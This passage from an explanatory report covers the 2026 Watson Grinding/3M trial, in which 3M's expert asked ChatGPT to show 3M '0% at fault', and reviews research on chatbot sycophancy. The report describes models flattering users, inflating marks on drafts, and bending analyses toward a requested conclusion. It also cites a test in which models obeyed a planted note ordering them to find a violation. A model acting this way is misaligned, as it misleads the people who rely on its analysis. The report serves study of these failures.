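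Experts can avoid most of the conflict by saving their own copy of the prompts and outputs, so that the provider can delete its copy without destroying the only evidence of how the expert worked. Greenberg Traurig advises lawyers and experts to agree before the first session on how they will preserve this material, and to check that the tool can export it. Bacina recommends keeping the prompts, chat logs and AI-written drafts in the expert's working file because the other side may ask for them.

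## The testimony, the verdict and what the AI episode changed

### How 3M's expert became the plaintiffs' witness

The jury heard about Autenrieth's prompts on the first day of the trial, 14 July 2026. *Fourth Bellwether Trial in Watson Grinding Explosion MDL Against 3M Begins* (Casady, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer Rob Kwok played a clip from the deposition during his opening statement. In the clip, lawyers asked Autenrieth about using AI to compile his report and pressed him on the request to find 3M 0% at fault. Kwok told the jurors they would hear from 3M's expert at the trial.

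A defence expert normally testifies after the plaintiffs have presented their evidence, and only if the defence calls him. Once the chat log was out, 3M had good reason not to call Autenrieth, and the jury might then never have seen him in person. The plaintiffs called him themselves, which Plagiarism Today describes as unusual. The Texas rules of evidence reduced the risk by letting a lawyer put leading questions to a witness identified with the other side, so the plaintiffs could question him much as they would in cross-examination. 3M's lawyers could then question him too and try to repair the damage.

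Plagiarism Today also writes that 3M "attempted to disqualify" Autenrieth as an expert witness. No other account of the trial mentions this, and the article doesn't describe 3M's filing, its reasons or the judge's ruling. The claim is a little odd, because parties try to disqualify the other side's experts and can usually just withdraw their own. 3M may have withdrawn him and then asked the judge, Kristen Brauchle Hawkins, to stop the plaintiffs from using him, on the grounds that questions about ChatGPT would prejudice the jury more than inform it, but this is a guess. Autenrieth did testify, so 3M must have lost or dropped any request to keep him off the stand entirely, though the judge may still have limited the questions.

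The Plagiarism Today writer takes the attempt as a sign that 3M hadn't known how heavily Autenrieth was using ChatGPT. The attempt is weak evidence of that, because a company that had known would have been just as keen to keep him away from the jury after the log came out.

### What he conceded on the stand

CBS News reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers claimed Autenrieth had designed the report to favour 3M. The prompts helped them attack his independence and his authorship of it.

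Irish Legal News reports that he made concessions about authorship, but he made none about his opinions or credentials. None of the accounts reports him agreeing that 3M's technicians did poor work or that he would have reached a different view without the chatbot.

So the jury could have accepted everything he conceded and still believed 3M's account of the engineering, much of which didn't depend on him. In her opening statement, 3M's lead trial lawyer, Zandra Foley, went through service invoices on which technicians had repeatedly noted that the detectors weren't communicating properly with the PLC, the plant's control computer. "They didn't do anything about it," she said of Watson Grinding's managers. Kwok showed the jury three years of the same invoices and said the notes were at best "unclear" about whether anyone needed to act.

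Jurors can judge for themselves whether an invoice is clear, but they are much less able to judge whether a careful technician would have stopped at writing a note, so they have to trust an expert. The prompts were therefore most damaging on that second question, where 3M most needed an expert. If 3M had no other engineer to give that opinion, it lost part of its evidence as well as some credibility. The reports of the trial don't mention a replacement.

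### Four notes and a verdict

After three weeks of testimony, jurors sent the judge four notes saying they were hopelessly deadlocked 9 to 3, according to *Jury Finds 3M Partially Responsible for Fatal 2020 Explosion, Awards $62.3M* (Casady, 2026). They reached a verdict on the afternoon of Monday 10 August, after nearly three full days of deliberation.

In a Texas civil case, ten of the twelve jurors can return a verdict, so a nine-to-three split was one vote short. If the nine favoured the plaintiffs, three jurors still sided with 3M after hearing the ChatGPT evidence. If the nine favoured 3M, most of the jury did, at least for a while. The split may also have been about something narrower, such as the percentages or the damages, but in any case the prompts did not make the decision easy.

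The jury found 3M 30% responsible, as Arnold & Itkin's *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026) announced the next day. That leaves 70% for Watson Grinding if the jurors blamed nobody else. They could have arrived at 30% by thinking that Watson Grinding was more than twice as much to blame as 3M. The figure could also be a compromise between jurors who wanted to clear 3M and jurors who wanted to blame it for more, but Texas judges instruct juries not to trade answers in this way.

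Arnold & Itkin reports an award of $61.5 million for 24 survivors, while Casady reports $62.3 million in a case with 30 plaintiffs. The most likely explanation is that the law firm counted only some of the plaintiffs. When the trial opened, the plaintiffs' lawyers included Ryan Pigg of the Buzbee Law Firm and Eric Dick of the Dick Law Firm, but neither is on the list of winning lawyers that Arnold & Itkin published after the verdict. If those two firms represented the other six plaintiffs, both totals could be right, and the six would share about $0.8 million.

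That would be roughly $130,000 each, against an average of nearly $2.6 million for the 24. The gap is large but plausible. According to Casady's report of the opening, the plaintiffs' injuries ranged from hearing loss to those that needed spine and neck surgery, and some plaintiffs were suing over damage to their homes. People with only property claims would get much less than people who had needed surgery.

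### What 3M would have to pay

Expert Institute, a company that supplies expert witnesses to lawyers, wrote that the jury had ordered 3M to pay $61.5 million. That figure is probably much too high. Under chapter 33 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code, a defendant generally pays only its own percentage of the damages, unless the jury finds it more than 50% responsible, in which case the plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from it.

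This matters only if $61.5 million is the total before the judge applies the percentages, which it almost certainly is. Texas jurors answer one question about the value of the plaintiffs' losses and another about how to divide responsibility, and the judge then multiplies the two. News reports usually give the total value of the losses. For example, Casady reported an award of about $1.9 million in the trial that ended in May 2026. That can't have been 3M's share, because the jury had cleared 3M and blamed Watson Grinding alone.

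3M's share of the August award is then:

- 30% of $61.5 million, or $18.45 million, for the 24 plaintiffs whom Arnold & Itkin counted
- 30% of $62.3 million, or about $18.7 million, for all 30

The plaintiffs will probably never collect most of the remaining 70%, about $43.6 million, because Watson Grinding no longer exists. In January 2023, a bankruptcy judge approved a $52 million settlement, paid by the company's insurers, for some of the victims (Shrake, 2025, *Jury Awards $118M for Victims of Watson Grinding Explosion*).

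Each percentage point of responsibility was therefore worth about $623,000 to 3M in this trial, nearly seven times what it reportedly paid for Autenrieth's work. The point that took 3M past 50% would have cost far more than any other, because 3M would then have owed Watson Grinding's share as well.

Interest will increase the $18.7 million, and earlier settlements might reduce what some plaintiffs can still recover. Punitive damages could also complicate the figure, since Texas doesn't apportion them. Arnold & Itkin says "the jury agreed" with the plaintiffs' charge of conscious indifference. That charge is close to the Texas definition of gross negligence, which can support punitive damages only if the jury is unanimous. Unanimity seems unlikely from a jury that had been stuck at 9 to 3, and the firm may just have meant that its clients won.

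### Comparing the four trials

The August trial was the fourth "bellwether" in the Watson Grinding litigation, a test case tried early so that both sides can judge what the thousands of similar claims are worth. Its verdict doesn't bind the other plaintiffs. The three earlier juries could not have heard about Autenrieth's prompts, because he typed the first one on 10 June 2026.

| Verdict | Plaintiffs | Damages found by the jury | 3M's share of responsibility | Jury heard about the prompts |
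|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2025 | 5 injured residents | $37.9 million | Verdict against 3M and Teledyne-Detcon together | No |
| 6 November 2025 | 7 residents | $118.7 million | 49% | No |
| 7 May 2026 | 6 business owners | About $1.9 million | 0% | No |
| 10 August 2026 | 30 residents | $62.3 million | 30% | Yes |

The first row comes from *Jury awards $38 million to 5 victims of 2020 Watson Grinding warehouse*, a local television report by Jones (2025). In a press release carried by EZ Newswire, the plaintiffs' side expected interest to push that judgment past $40 million. The jury in the second trial awarded $118,702,783.83 before interest, according to *Harris County Jury Awards $118.7 Million in Second Watson Grinding Explosion Trial* (2025), a press release from Kwok's firm in The National Law Review. The firm counts five plaintiffs in that release, but Shrake counts seven, as does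 Jones (2025) in *Jury awarded $118 million in damages to 7 victims*.

The verdicts don't settle whether the ChatGPT evidence hurt 3M. The company's share was 30% in August, up from nothing in May but 19 points lower than in November. The August jury's award averages about $2.1 million per plaintiff, compared with about $17 million in November and $7.6 million in the first trial. The plaintiffs had different injuries, so these averages are a poor guide to how angry each jury was with 3M.

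3M would have paid about $58.2 million of the November award, more than three times its share of the August award. Jurors assigned 49% of the responsibility to 3M and 49% to Watson Grinding, according to another release from the plaintiffs' side on EZ Newswire, so they must have assigned the remaining 2% to someone else. If they had assigned it to 3M, its share would have been 51% and the plaintiffs could have pursued it for the full $118.7 million.

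The trials differed in many ways besides the prompts. Martínez (2026) also reported in *Jury Says 3M Not Liable In Texas Explosion* that the May plaintiffs were business and property owners. After losing that trial, Kwok said that the damages had been modest compared with the disaster's human impact, and that later trials would include people whose homes and families it had affected. Jurors might well be more inclined to hold a solvent defendant liable when the plaintiff is someone who needed neck surgery than when it is a furniture shop, even though a plaintiff's injuries have no bearing on whether 3M serviced the detectors properly.

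The testimony also changed between the trials. In the November trial, Watson Grinding had invoked the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional right not to incriminate oneself, according to the plaintiffs' release. John Watson, the company's former chief executive, was expected to do the same at the May trial, but he surprised the court by answering some questions. He admitted knowing that the light switch wasn't explosion-proof, and Foley then showed him a company document from November 2008 that called for explosion-proof measures on all electrical systems. This testimony and his concession about turning off the gas strongly supported 3M's case that somebody else was to blame. The jury cleared 3M the next day after less than five hours of deliberation.

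Some of the most damaging testimony against 3M had nothing to do with AI. After the November verdict, Will Moye, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, said that the lead service technician had "admitted on the stand that 3M broke its promise to the community". That is a winning lawyer's summary, and the technician may have put it quite differently. Expert Institute's account of the August trial mentions testimony that 3M had known for years before the explosion that the detection system was defective. If a 3M employee admitted knowing that the alarms didn't work, that would be enough to explain a 30% finding, even if Autenrieth had written his report without AI. But 3M's defence was that it knew about the fault and reported it, so the plaintiffs also had to persuade the jury that 3M should have done more.

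The plaintiffs' lawyers had also had three trials to learn what persuades a jury. In May, Kwok argued that 3M should have shut the plant down. In July, he conceded much of 3M's case before 3M could make it. He told the jurors that "Watson made all kinds of mistakes" and that an explosion can have more than one cause. He held up a small alarm with a red light on top and said the explosion would never have happened if Watson Grinding had spent $200 on one like it for the coating booths. This was a more modest theory, which a juror who mostly blamed Watson Grinding could readily accept, and it fits the 30% verdict well.

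3M's legal team was different too. Steve Schleicher, who gave its closing argument in May, was not among the lawyers Casady listed at the start of the July trial, though Foley appeared in both trials. Each of the last three trials had a different judge, and their rulings on evidence may have differed. Different juries can also disagree about the same facts, especially when the case is close enough to keep twelve jurors from agreeing for days.

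The prompts probably hurt 3M somewhat. The plaintiffs' lawyers clearly expected them to, since Kwok spent part of his opening statement on them. With the jury one vote short of a verdict, even a small effect could have decided the outcome. But 3M had already lost two of the three earlier trials, where ChatGPT wasn't an issue, so it could easily have lost this one without the prompts.

### What an experiment could show

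Researchers could answer this better with mock jurors than anyone can with four trials. They could show several hundred people the same recorded testimony about the gas detectors, tell a random half of them about the prompts, and compare the percentages the two groups assign to 3M. A third group could be told that the expert drafted with ChatGPT but asked it a neutral question, which would help show whether jurors dislike AI-written reports or dislike an expert who asks for 0%. If they dislike AI-written reports, any use of a chatbot would be risky in front of a jury, whereas a dislike of the request for 0% would mainly be a problem for experts who write prompts like Autenrieth's.

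Older research on paid experts gives some reason to expect an effect. In 2000 the psychologists Joel Cooper and Isaac Neuhaus published three experiments on what they called the "hired gun" effect, in which mock jurors judged a case about exposure to a toxic chemical. They tended to dislike and disbelieve experts who earned high fees and testified often, mainly when the testimony was hard to follow. This is presumably because people who can't assess an argument judge the person making it instead.

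Testimony about signals between gas detectors and an industrial computer is hard to follow. A written request to show "how 3M is 0% at fault" is also much more direct evidence of partisanship than a high hourly rate, so it might have a larger effect. But mock jurors usually spend an hour or two on a simplified case. The Houston jurors heard three weeks of evidence from many witnesses and deliberated for nearly three days, so they had plenty of time to notice that who wrote the expert's report made no difference to the invoices.

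### The appeal and the trials still to come

3M says that the evidence and the law do not support the August verdict and that it will appeal, according to Neural IT's *$61.5 Million Verdict in Watson Grinding Explosion Case Puts 3M in Spotlight*, which relays the Houston Chronicle's reporting. The company said much the same after the November verdict.

The appeal against the first verdict matters most and is further along. 3M and Teledyne-Detcon filed their opening briefs with the First Court of Appeals in Houston in spring 2026. 3M argues that a ruling in its favour on duty and causation would "dispose of the entire litigation". It may be right, since the later verdicts rest on the same service visits. Autenrieth's prompts would not affect the question of duty, because judges decide whether a company owes a legal duty and don't need to rely on an engineer's credibility to do so.

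3M might also argue that Judge Hawkins should not have let the plaintiffs call Autenrieth or question him about ChatGPT. To win that argument in Texas, it would have to show that it objected at the trial, that the ruling was wrong and that the mistake probably led to an improper judgment. This would be slightly awkward for both sides. 3M would have to argue that the prompts swayed the jury, and it could cite the four notes as evidence that the case was close. The plaintiffs would have to argue that the jury would have found against 3M without the prompts, even though they chose to play them on the first day.

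Expert Institute reports that the plaintiffs won't receive any of the money until the appeals are over, which could take years. More than 2,000 other plaintiffs are waiting for trial dates. The court had set another trial against 3M for October 2026, but no verdict appears to have been reported by early December, and the trial may have been postponed or settled. A trial with similar plaintiffs and a different defence expert would be a better comparison with the August trial than any of the first three, although the lawyers on both sides would have learned from the August trial.

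## Why a chatbot argues for the conclusion it is given, and whether the expert's review corrects it

The quotation in the CBS News headline, "They have biases", could mean three different things about a chatbot. The chatbot may argue for a conclusion because the user asked it to. Its training may have given it a tendency to agree with its user (sycophancy), which would affect its answers even to open questions. Or it may have picked up a slant from its training text, in which case it would lean the same way for every user.

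### What the prompts in this case show

The prompts that Koebler quotes show Autenrieth ordering a conclusion. A human ghostwriter with the same instructions would also have defended 3M.

Language models readily follow instructions to reach a given conclusion, even against the evidence. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested five models on human rights cases, adding to the facts a fake registry note that told the model to find a violation whatever the facts were. The models obeyed in 73% to 96% of cases. The test used only 30 cases and included some small models, so the exact rates probably don't carry over to ChatGPT.

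The evidence of sycophancy in the log is weaker. The strongest sign is the series of rising marks, but these may reflect real improvement rather than flattery. One test would be to submit the same draft as the opposing expert's work and see whether the mark fell. Whether the log shows sycophancy also depends on the definition. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers use the word for agreeing with false claims, for excessive praise and for withholding criticism. An overly generous mark would be excessive praise, whereas the first draft looks more like the chatbot simply following instructions.

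Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2026) also note in *BASIL* that a model may change its answer because the user has given it information. If an engineer who has read the case files writes that the technician was careful, a sensible reader would treat that as some evidence of the technician's care, but not as evidence that 3M's share of the blame was exactly zero.

The published prompts contain no evidence that the chatbot's training text slanted its answers. To test for a slant, someone would have to ask the same neutral question about the service records several times, changing only the service company's name, and compare how favorable the answers were to each company.

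Sycophancy and following instructions need different remedies. If OpenAI removed all sycophancy, ChatGPT could still write a one-sided report for a user who asked for one, just as it can write a closing speech. It might add a warning that 0% isn't an engineering finding, an objection it raised when Autenrieth asked it to play opposing counsel.

### How human ratings can reward agreement

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. That alone doesn't make it a good assistant, so developers train it further on people's judgements. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second AI system that gives every answer a score, *r*. They fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring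 answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The reward model is trained on raters' preferences, and raters often can't check whether an answer is true, so a chatbot can learn to agree with users even though nobody tells it to. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters choose that one 56% of the time. The gap between the scores is then ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. Under the usual form of the penalty, full training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(0.24/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise elevenfold, so a model that used to give each answer half the time would now agree with the user about 92% of the time. Real training mixes in many other signals, so this only illustrates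 how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, found such a preference in about 15,000 human comparisons of answers, which they analysed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer won. They also tested five chatbots of the time, which gave kinder feedback on a text if the user claimed to like it. Anyone who asks a chatbot to mark his own report may therefore get too high a mark if he shows that he likes it.

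The ratings explain only part of the sycophancy. Sharma's team found some in models before they were trained on the ratings, perhaps because people often agree with each other in the text the models first learned from.

Developers can also make the problem worse by training models on user feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

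### The study of 11 models

The best-known measurement of sycophancy concerns quarrels and personal decisions. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports how 11 models answered 11,587 prompts. About 3,000 were general requests for advice. Another 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the researchers chose posts where readers had voted that the poster was. The rest described harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature. A language model sorted the answers by whether they affirmed the user's action.

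The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. On the general requests, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, and The Decoder, a news site about AI, reads the gap between models and people as 38 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model. The average gap for these requests was 48 points, so a typical model affirmed the action about 87% of the time. Misreading the gap as a relative increase of 48% would give only 58%.

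The rate leaves out answers that didn't clearly take a side, which were most of the answers to the general requests. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the author 51% of the time. The human rate was 0% only because the researchers had picked posts that readers condemned.

Cheng's team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read either an affirming reply or a critical one. Those who read the affirming reply rated themselves more "in the right" than those who read the critical one, by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns, and the difference was 25%, or about one point on a seven-point scale. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made no detectable difference.

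Participants didn't seem to notice the flattery. They rated the agreeable and critical chatbots as equally objective, according to Stanford's summary of the study, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). They also preferred the agreeable one, rating its answers 9% higher in quality, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in the preprint. They warned that such ratings can feed back into training and make chatbots more flattering.

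An engineer assessing gas detectors has more to check his opinion against than someone who has fallen out with a friend, so these effects may not be as large for him. But an expert witness also has to judge how sure to be. After weeks of using a chatbot that keeps improving his case, he may be more confident than the service records justify and sincerely believe he reached that confidence on his own.

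The 11 models included GPT-4o, which was already old when the article came out. Published accounts of the 3M case don't give the version of ChatGPT Autenrieth used in June 2026, but it was probably much newer than GPT-4o. Experiments on more recent models have mostly measured something closer to what he did.

### Experiments that name the wanted result

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, ran the experiment that most resembles Autenrieth's first prompt. They invented price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had gone through a merger. Because they made up the data, they knew that the merger had raised prices by about 4.2% on average by the end of the period. The rise came gradually and only in three of six departments, so a competent but simple analysis would find about 2%.

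They gave 14 models the same data and question, wording the request in one of three ways. The neutral request began, "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger." The other two began "I want to show that" and named either a price rise or no rise as the conclusion. Most models answered each request 30 times.

The best models of the time bent towards the wish. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 reported much smaller price rises when the user wanted to show that there hadn't been any. Allen and Peterson measured this as the share of a model's neutral estimate that disappeared under pressure:

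(neutral estimate − pressured estimate) / neutral estimate

A model that found 2% when asked neutrally and 0.5% under pressure would score 0.75. The models that were most accurate under the neutral request tended to move furthest toward the wanted answer under pressure. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can analyse the data in more ways has more ways to reach that answer, and is better at working out what the user wants.

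That may be true, but part of the pattern could have a simpler explanation. If a weak model finds no clear effect when asked neutrally, its estimate has little room to move when the user asks for no effect. The measure also becomes erratic when the neutral estimate is close to zero, and 14 models is a small sample. These are reasons to doubt the supposed trade-off between accuracy and firmness, but several of the strongest models still moved their estimates.

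One might object that a user who writes "I want to show" is asking for help with an argument, and a helpful assistant should give it. Allen and Peterson reply that a model can help with the presentation without changing the estimates. Their reply works well for a price rise, which has a correct value, but less well for whether a technician did enough, where the presentation and the finding are hard to separate.

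Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, did separate them. They used two AI agents that write and run their own analyses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent tested 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 teams of human researchers had already analysed. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Code concluded in 2 of the 20 runs that the data supported the hypothesis. When the prompt told it to try several defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18.

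Its estimates had hardly changed. The share that were clearly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19% to 26%, which could be chance. The main change was in how it turned the estimates into a verdict. Under the ordinary prompt, it quoted a rule it had set in advance in half of its conclusions, for example that four of six measures had to be clearly negative. It did so in only two conclusions under the other prompt. Codex barely changed under the same instruction, going from 3 supportive verdicts to 5, so language models don't all respond this strongly.

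An expert report on 3M could go wrong in the same way. Every draft could describe the invoices and the disconnected detectors accurately, and the conclusion that the technician met the standard of care could still come from the prompt. Autenrieth could have guarded against this by writing down, before he opened ChatGPT, what a careful technician does after finding a disconnected detector.

Alizadeh's team also tried a prompt that said only that the researcher believes immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, changes small enough to be noise. Telling a chatbot what the researcher believes may bias it less than telling it which results to select. Allen and Peterson's wording, "I want to show", falls between the two, and it changed their models' estimates.

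A biased prompt can also look harmless when the client is in the right. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post, describes a test in which Codex judged whether it could reproduce published findings. A prompt that encouraged it to confirm them raised its accuracy on sound findings from 62% to 74%, but lowered its detection of unsound ones from 90% to 60%. If 3M's technicians did everything the trade expects, asking ChatGPT to defend them might have produced a good report, but it would probably have produced a similar one if they hadn't.

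How far a prompt can push the answer also depends on the evidence. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model fixed summaries of four invented studies and asked for 480 reports under four instructions. When told to be brutally critical, the model misdescribed a study with a real and consistent effect in 29 of 30 reports, mostly by treating the effect as suspect. But another study had a flaw that was plain from its summary, because the length of the answers explained the apparent result. The model got the substance of that study right in all 120 reports, though its tone still changed.

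The oddest result came from a study that was too small to settle anything. With an instruction to search for positive signs, all 30 reports on it were wrong, but mostly because they stated too confidently that there was no effect. This wasn't what the user wanted. A one-sided request can evidently spoil an analysis without even delivering the desired answer. (Another language model marked these reports, and a more lenient marker might have passed some of them.)

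In the 3M case, the missing connection between the detectors and the plant's control computer is like the plain flaw, because a report would probably mention it whatever the prompt said. Whether the technicians' notes about it were clear enough is a matter of judgement, so the wording of a prompt could make a big difference there.

### Asking the chatbot for both sides

A chatbot is much less likely to produce a factually wrong report when it isn't told what to conclude. In Balani and Panda's experiment, 5 of 240 reports were factually wrong when the instruction was neutral or asked for complete honesty, compared with 83 of 240 under the two one-sided instructions.

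Adding some balance to a one-sided job seems to help less. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models summarise 200 decisions of Switzerland's highest court from the standpoint of a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one side. The prosecutor's prompt required attention to facts for and against the accused, while the lawyers' prompts required the model to anticipate and refute counterarguments. The lawyers' summaries left out more of the facts than the judge's. Another model rated the summaries for bias on a scale from 0 to 10. It gave the judge's about 6.5, the prosecutor's 0.15 more and the lawyers' about 0.5 more.

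The prosecutor's summaries may have stayed close to the judge's because of the instruction to consider both sides, or because prosecutors have a more neutral role in Swiss law. The experiment had no prosecutor without the instruction, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The slant was also hard to detect by counting facts. The defence summaries included favourable facts at a rate only 1 to 4 percentage points higher than unfavourable ones, and summaries written for nobody in particular had a slightly larger gap. But the reviewers with Swiss legal training judged all the defence summaries by OpenAI's o1 model to be favourable to the defence. They read only a handful of criminal cases, but their judgments suggest that much of the slant comes from order, emphasis and wording, so an expert who checks a draft fact by fact could miss it.

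Autenrieth's request for a rebuttal of the opposing expert was closer to the lawyers' prompts than to the prosecutor's.

According to Stanford, Cheng's team found that a model becomes more critical if it has to begin its answer with the words "wait a minute". But a more critical answer isn't always more accurate, as Balani and Panda found with their brutal instruction.

Allen and Peterson recommend asking the same question in a confirming, a disconfirming and a neutral form, and distrusting any conclusion that changes between them. An expert would ask ChatGPT to argue that 3M's technician fell short, then to argue that he didn't, and then ask which argument is better supported. This works only if the expert decides beforehand to take all three answers seriously. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares repeated prompting to p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a statistically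 significant result. An expert who asks three times and keeps the answer the client likes is doing the same thing.

### Whether review makes the draft the expert's own

Autenrieth's defence depends on his having critically read, and agreed with, the passages that Irish Legal News reports he kept from ChatGPT's first draft. Experts can do this, but several lines of research suggest that people who start from somebody else's answer stay closer to it than they realise.

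Anchoring is a well-known bias in which a number pulls later estimates toward it, even when it deserves no weight. In 1987 the psychologists Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked estate agents in Arizona to value a house. The agents visited it and got thick packets of information that were identical except for the asking price. Agents who saw an asking price of $65,900 valued the house at about $68,000 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at about $75,000. So roughly 40% of the difference in asking price carried over into their valuations. Most of them denied that the asking price had influenced them much.

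The study is relevant because its participants were experienced and had inspected the evidence themselves. An expert who reads all the case files with "0%" already at the top of the draft is in a similar position. In this case, though, the number came from Autenrieth's own prompt, so ChatGPT at most reinforced an existing anchor.

Reviewers also miss plain errors. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced readers were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced readers were right about 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Expertise helped a lot, but wrong suggestions still made the most experienced readers much less accurate.

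The same happens with longer written work. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem they had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the right recommendation, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. The consultants could find the correct answer in their materials by comparing the interviews with the spreadsheet, but a fluent draft made that comparison seem unnecessary.

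Writing with an AI can change opinions too. In a 2023 study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest arguments for one side. They argued more for that side in their posts and leaned further towards it in a survey afterwards. Most didn't notice that the assistant was slanted. In later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warning people about the slant didn't prevent the effect.

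If a draft can persuade the expert who edits it, it is harder to claim that the opinions were Autenrieth's own. An expert can honestly testify that he believes every sentence and still hold some of those beliefs because ChatGPT expressed them well, so his sincerity doesn't show that he formed them independently.

These studies may not apply well to Autenrieth. Most participants spent minutes or hours on an unfamiliar task and faced no cross-examination, whereas he billed 174 hours and knew that opposing lawyers would attack the report. He may also have made up his mind about the technicians before he typed anything. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people rely less on wrong AI suggestions if they have to commit to their own answer first.

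The order of work therefore matters more than the amount of editing. An expert who asks for the conclusion first can rewrite half the sentences and still miss evidence the draft left out, such as an awkward invoice, because editing is much better at catching false statements than omissions.

### Experts leaned towards their clients before chatbots

Psychologists have measured adversarial allegiance, the drift of an expert's opinion towards the side that hired them, in people who worked without AI. It would therefore be wrong to compare Autenrieth's report with an imaginary neutral expert's.

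In 2013, Daniel Murrie and colleagues ran the most important experiment. They recruited 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, trained them for two days in two standard methods of assessing sex offenders, and later paid them to score case files. A lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes and led them to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. In fact, the researchers had assigned the sides at random, and everyone got the same four files.

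Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. On a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires the scorer to judge things like remorse and superficial charm, the gap reached about 0.85 of a standard deviation in one case. If both groups' scores followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%. The gaps were smaller on the other instrument, which relies mostly on facts such as age and previous convictions.

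A short meeting and a modest fee swayed many trained professionals, though not all. As with the language models, the shift was larger where the evidence left more room for judgement. The effects could be larger in real cases, because lawyers choose their experts rather than assigning them at random. In an earlier study of 23 real trials, Murrie's team found that opposing experts' psychopathy checklist scores for the same offender agreed far less than scores in research normally do, and usually differed in the direction that suited each side.

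Nobody seems to have repeated the 2013 experiment exactly or run it with engineers, but related experiments had similar results. In another 2013 study, Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner asked people to act as prosecutor or defence counsel and then predict the court's decision. The participants' predictions favoured the side they had represented, even when they could earn a substantial reward for accuracy. In 2020, Dan Simon and colleagues found that people assigned to one side of a dispute came to see the evidence as favouring that side.

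Experts are also poor judges of their own bias. In a 2018 survey by Patricia Zapf and colleagues of more than 1,000 forensic evaluators, most thought that bias was a problem in their field, but only about half thought it affected their own judgements.

### Whether ChatGPT added to the allegiance or recorded it

The ChatGPT log mostly recorded Autenrieth's bias toward his own side. ChatGPT can't have caused that bias, because he gave the instruction to show 0% fault before it had written anything. The experts in Murrie's study left no such record. Each of them could have explained a score with reasons from the file, and only the comparison between two randomly assigned groups showed that their side had affected their scores. Without the log, the plaintiffs' lawyers would have had to rely on the usual evidence, Autenrieth's fee and the content of his report.

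ChatGPT probably contributed as well. An expert who builds a defence of 3M by hand has to read the files, and may find a reason to soften the opinion. A chatbot can supply a complete argument before the expert has found any such reason, then produce more versions on request and give them encouraging marks. A partisan human assistant could do much of this, but few would produce a 14-section draft in 17 minutes, and some would question the 0% figure.

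Used differently, a chatbot might reduce allegiance. In the immigration data, human teams whose members favoured tougher immigration policy got slightly more negative estimates than neutral teams. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave the AI agents a similar belief in the prompt, the agents' average estimates didn't move in that direction. The difference between the human teams was tiny, so this is only weak evidence. Still, a hired expert might well learn something by giving ChatGPT the service records without saying who the client is and asking whether the technician did enough. But the case files usually make the client obvious, and the expert has to want to know the answer.

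A version of Murrie's experiment could measure both effects. Researchers would give engineers the same maintenance records, tell half that the service company had hired them and half that the victims had, and let some on each side use a chatbot. If the two sides' opinions differed more among engineers with the chatbot, the chatbot would be adding to allegiance. A third group could use it only after writing down an opinion, to test whether deciding first protects an expert as well as it seems to.

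## When courts admit or exclude expert opinion prepared with AI

A judge can exclude an expert's opinion (keep it from the jury) if it isn't reliable enough. None of the accounts of the Houston trial describes a ruling on whether Autenrieth's opinions were reliable, and the plaintiffs had little reason to ask for one once they had decided to call him as a witness themselves. Judges elsewhere have had to decide what to do with experts who used AI to write a report, find sources or check a figure.

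### The test for an expert's opinion

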